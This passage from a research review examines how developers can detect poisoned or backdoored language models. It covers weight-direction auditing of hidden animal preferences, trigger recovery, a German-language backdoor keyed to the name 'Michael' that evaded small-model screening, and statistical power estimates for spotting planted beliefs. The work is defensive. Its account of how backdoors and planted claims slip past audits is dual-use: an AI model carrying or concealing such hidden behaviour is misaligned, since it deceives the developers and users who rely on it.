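where $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Suppose three datasets move the model 1.05, 1.05 and 0.9 units towards a trait, and 2, 10 and 6 units towards a skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the skill dominates the average change. Dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill.

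The researchers tested this on ten tasks with teachers that preferred particular animals. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and applied it to the model trained on the tenth. In every case, subtracting some amount of the weight change along that direction removed the preference without reducing task performance. A much larger change along the same direction made the models mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an auditor could use this to identify the hidden trait.

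All of these tests used one 7-billion-parameter model, low-rank fine-tuning and animal preferences that came from a system prompt. The method returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait. It would also miss a belief that the teacher and student both got from their base model, because learning from the teacher would not add it. A claim about Texas might affect too few of the datasets to produce a consistent change.

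### Not knowing which belief to look for

Most of these defences work only if the developer knows what someone planted. Developers must know the true answer to a particular question to correct the model, and must know the trait to use Liu and colleagues' penalty. Backdoor researchers often make a similar assumption. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assembled about 800 backdoored models to test whether a defender can recover the trigger. They assume that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

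Chaudhari and colleagues proposed task-specific rules to reduce this problem in distillation but did not test them. A rule for product-review summaries could forbid recommending other products, and a rule for code could allow only approved libraries. The first rule would catch their planted advertisement without naming the brand. Neither rule would catch a false answer to a direct question about Texas, because it looks like any other factual answer.

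A developer could instead train a small model on a suspicious dataset and look for changes in its behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* shows that this test can fail for backdoors. After training on 5,000 number lists from a teacher told to answer in German, the student never answered in German, so the dataset passed the test. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the trigger, the name Michael.

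Draganov and colleagues also audited finished models by asking open-ended questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and by giving them unfinished sentences, such as "My loyalty is to". These audits sometimes revealed that an attack had taken place. They are better at detecting strong general preferences than a single wrong fact, which may never come up in an open-ended conversation.

### Marker facts and the number of test questions

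Zhang and colleagues proposed using harmless planted facts as markers in a real training run. The developer would know what to look for and could test the same facts after each stage. Wei and colleagues similarly put invented biographies into the pretraining data of research models to study memorisation.

The main difficulty is detecting small effects. Suppose the poison raises the share of answers that favour the planted claim by 3 percentage points over a clean model. If both models answer the same questions, the number of questions needed is approximately

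$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{\delta^2},$$

where $d$ is the share of questions on which the models' results differ and $\delta$ is the shift, here 0.03. The constants set the false-alarm rate at 5% and the chance of detecting a real shift at 80%.

| Test design | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Same questions, results differ on 10% | 870 |
| Same questions, results differ on 20% | 1,740 |
| Same questions, results differ on 30% | 2,610 |
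| Different questions for each model | 4,350 per model |

With 60 questions, Graf and colleagues' study could reliably detect only shifts of about 16 points or more, if the models' results differed on 20% of the questions. This assumes that the questions are independent. Hundreds of rewordings of one comparison between Citroen and Renault would not be independent, so they would provide less information than the same number of questions about different claims.

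Asking more questions also doesn't remove the variation between training runs. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 3-point shift would take about seven clean and seven poisoned runs, even with unlimited questions. That would be far too expensive for a large model.

Marker facts could avoid the need for a separate clean model. A developer could invent pairs of products, choose one product in each pair at random, and plant statements favouring it. If the statements had no effect, the model would favour the chosen product in half of the pairs on average. Detecting a rise from 50% to 53% would take about 2,180 pairs with one question each. With 100 statements per pair and 50 tokens per statement, the markers would make up about 11 million tokens, or 0.0002% of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. Varying the number of statements per pair would show how many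 a claim needs to survive. But invented products have no true statements competing with the planted ones, so the results would not show how well the Texas claim survives.

Without markers, an auditor has to search for the belief. Checking 10,000 possible claims for a 3-point shift would take about 6,500 questions per claim, or 65 million in total. This assumes that the models' results differ on 20% of questions and that the auditor accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm across the whole search. The search would still miss any claim outside those 10,000.
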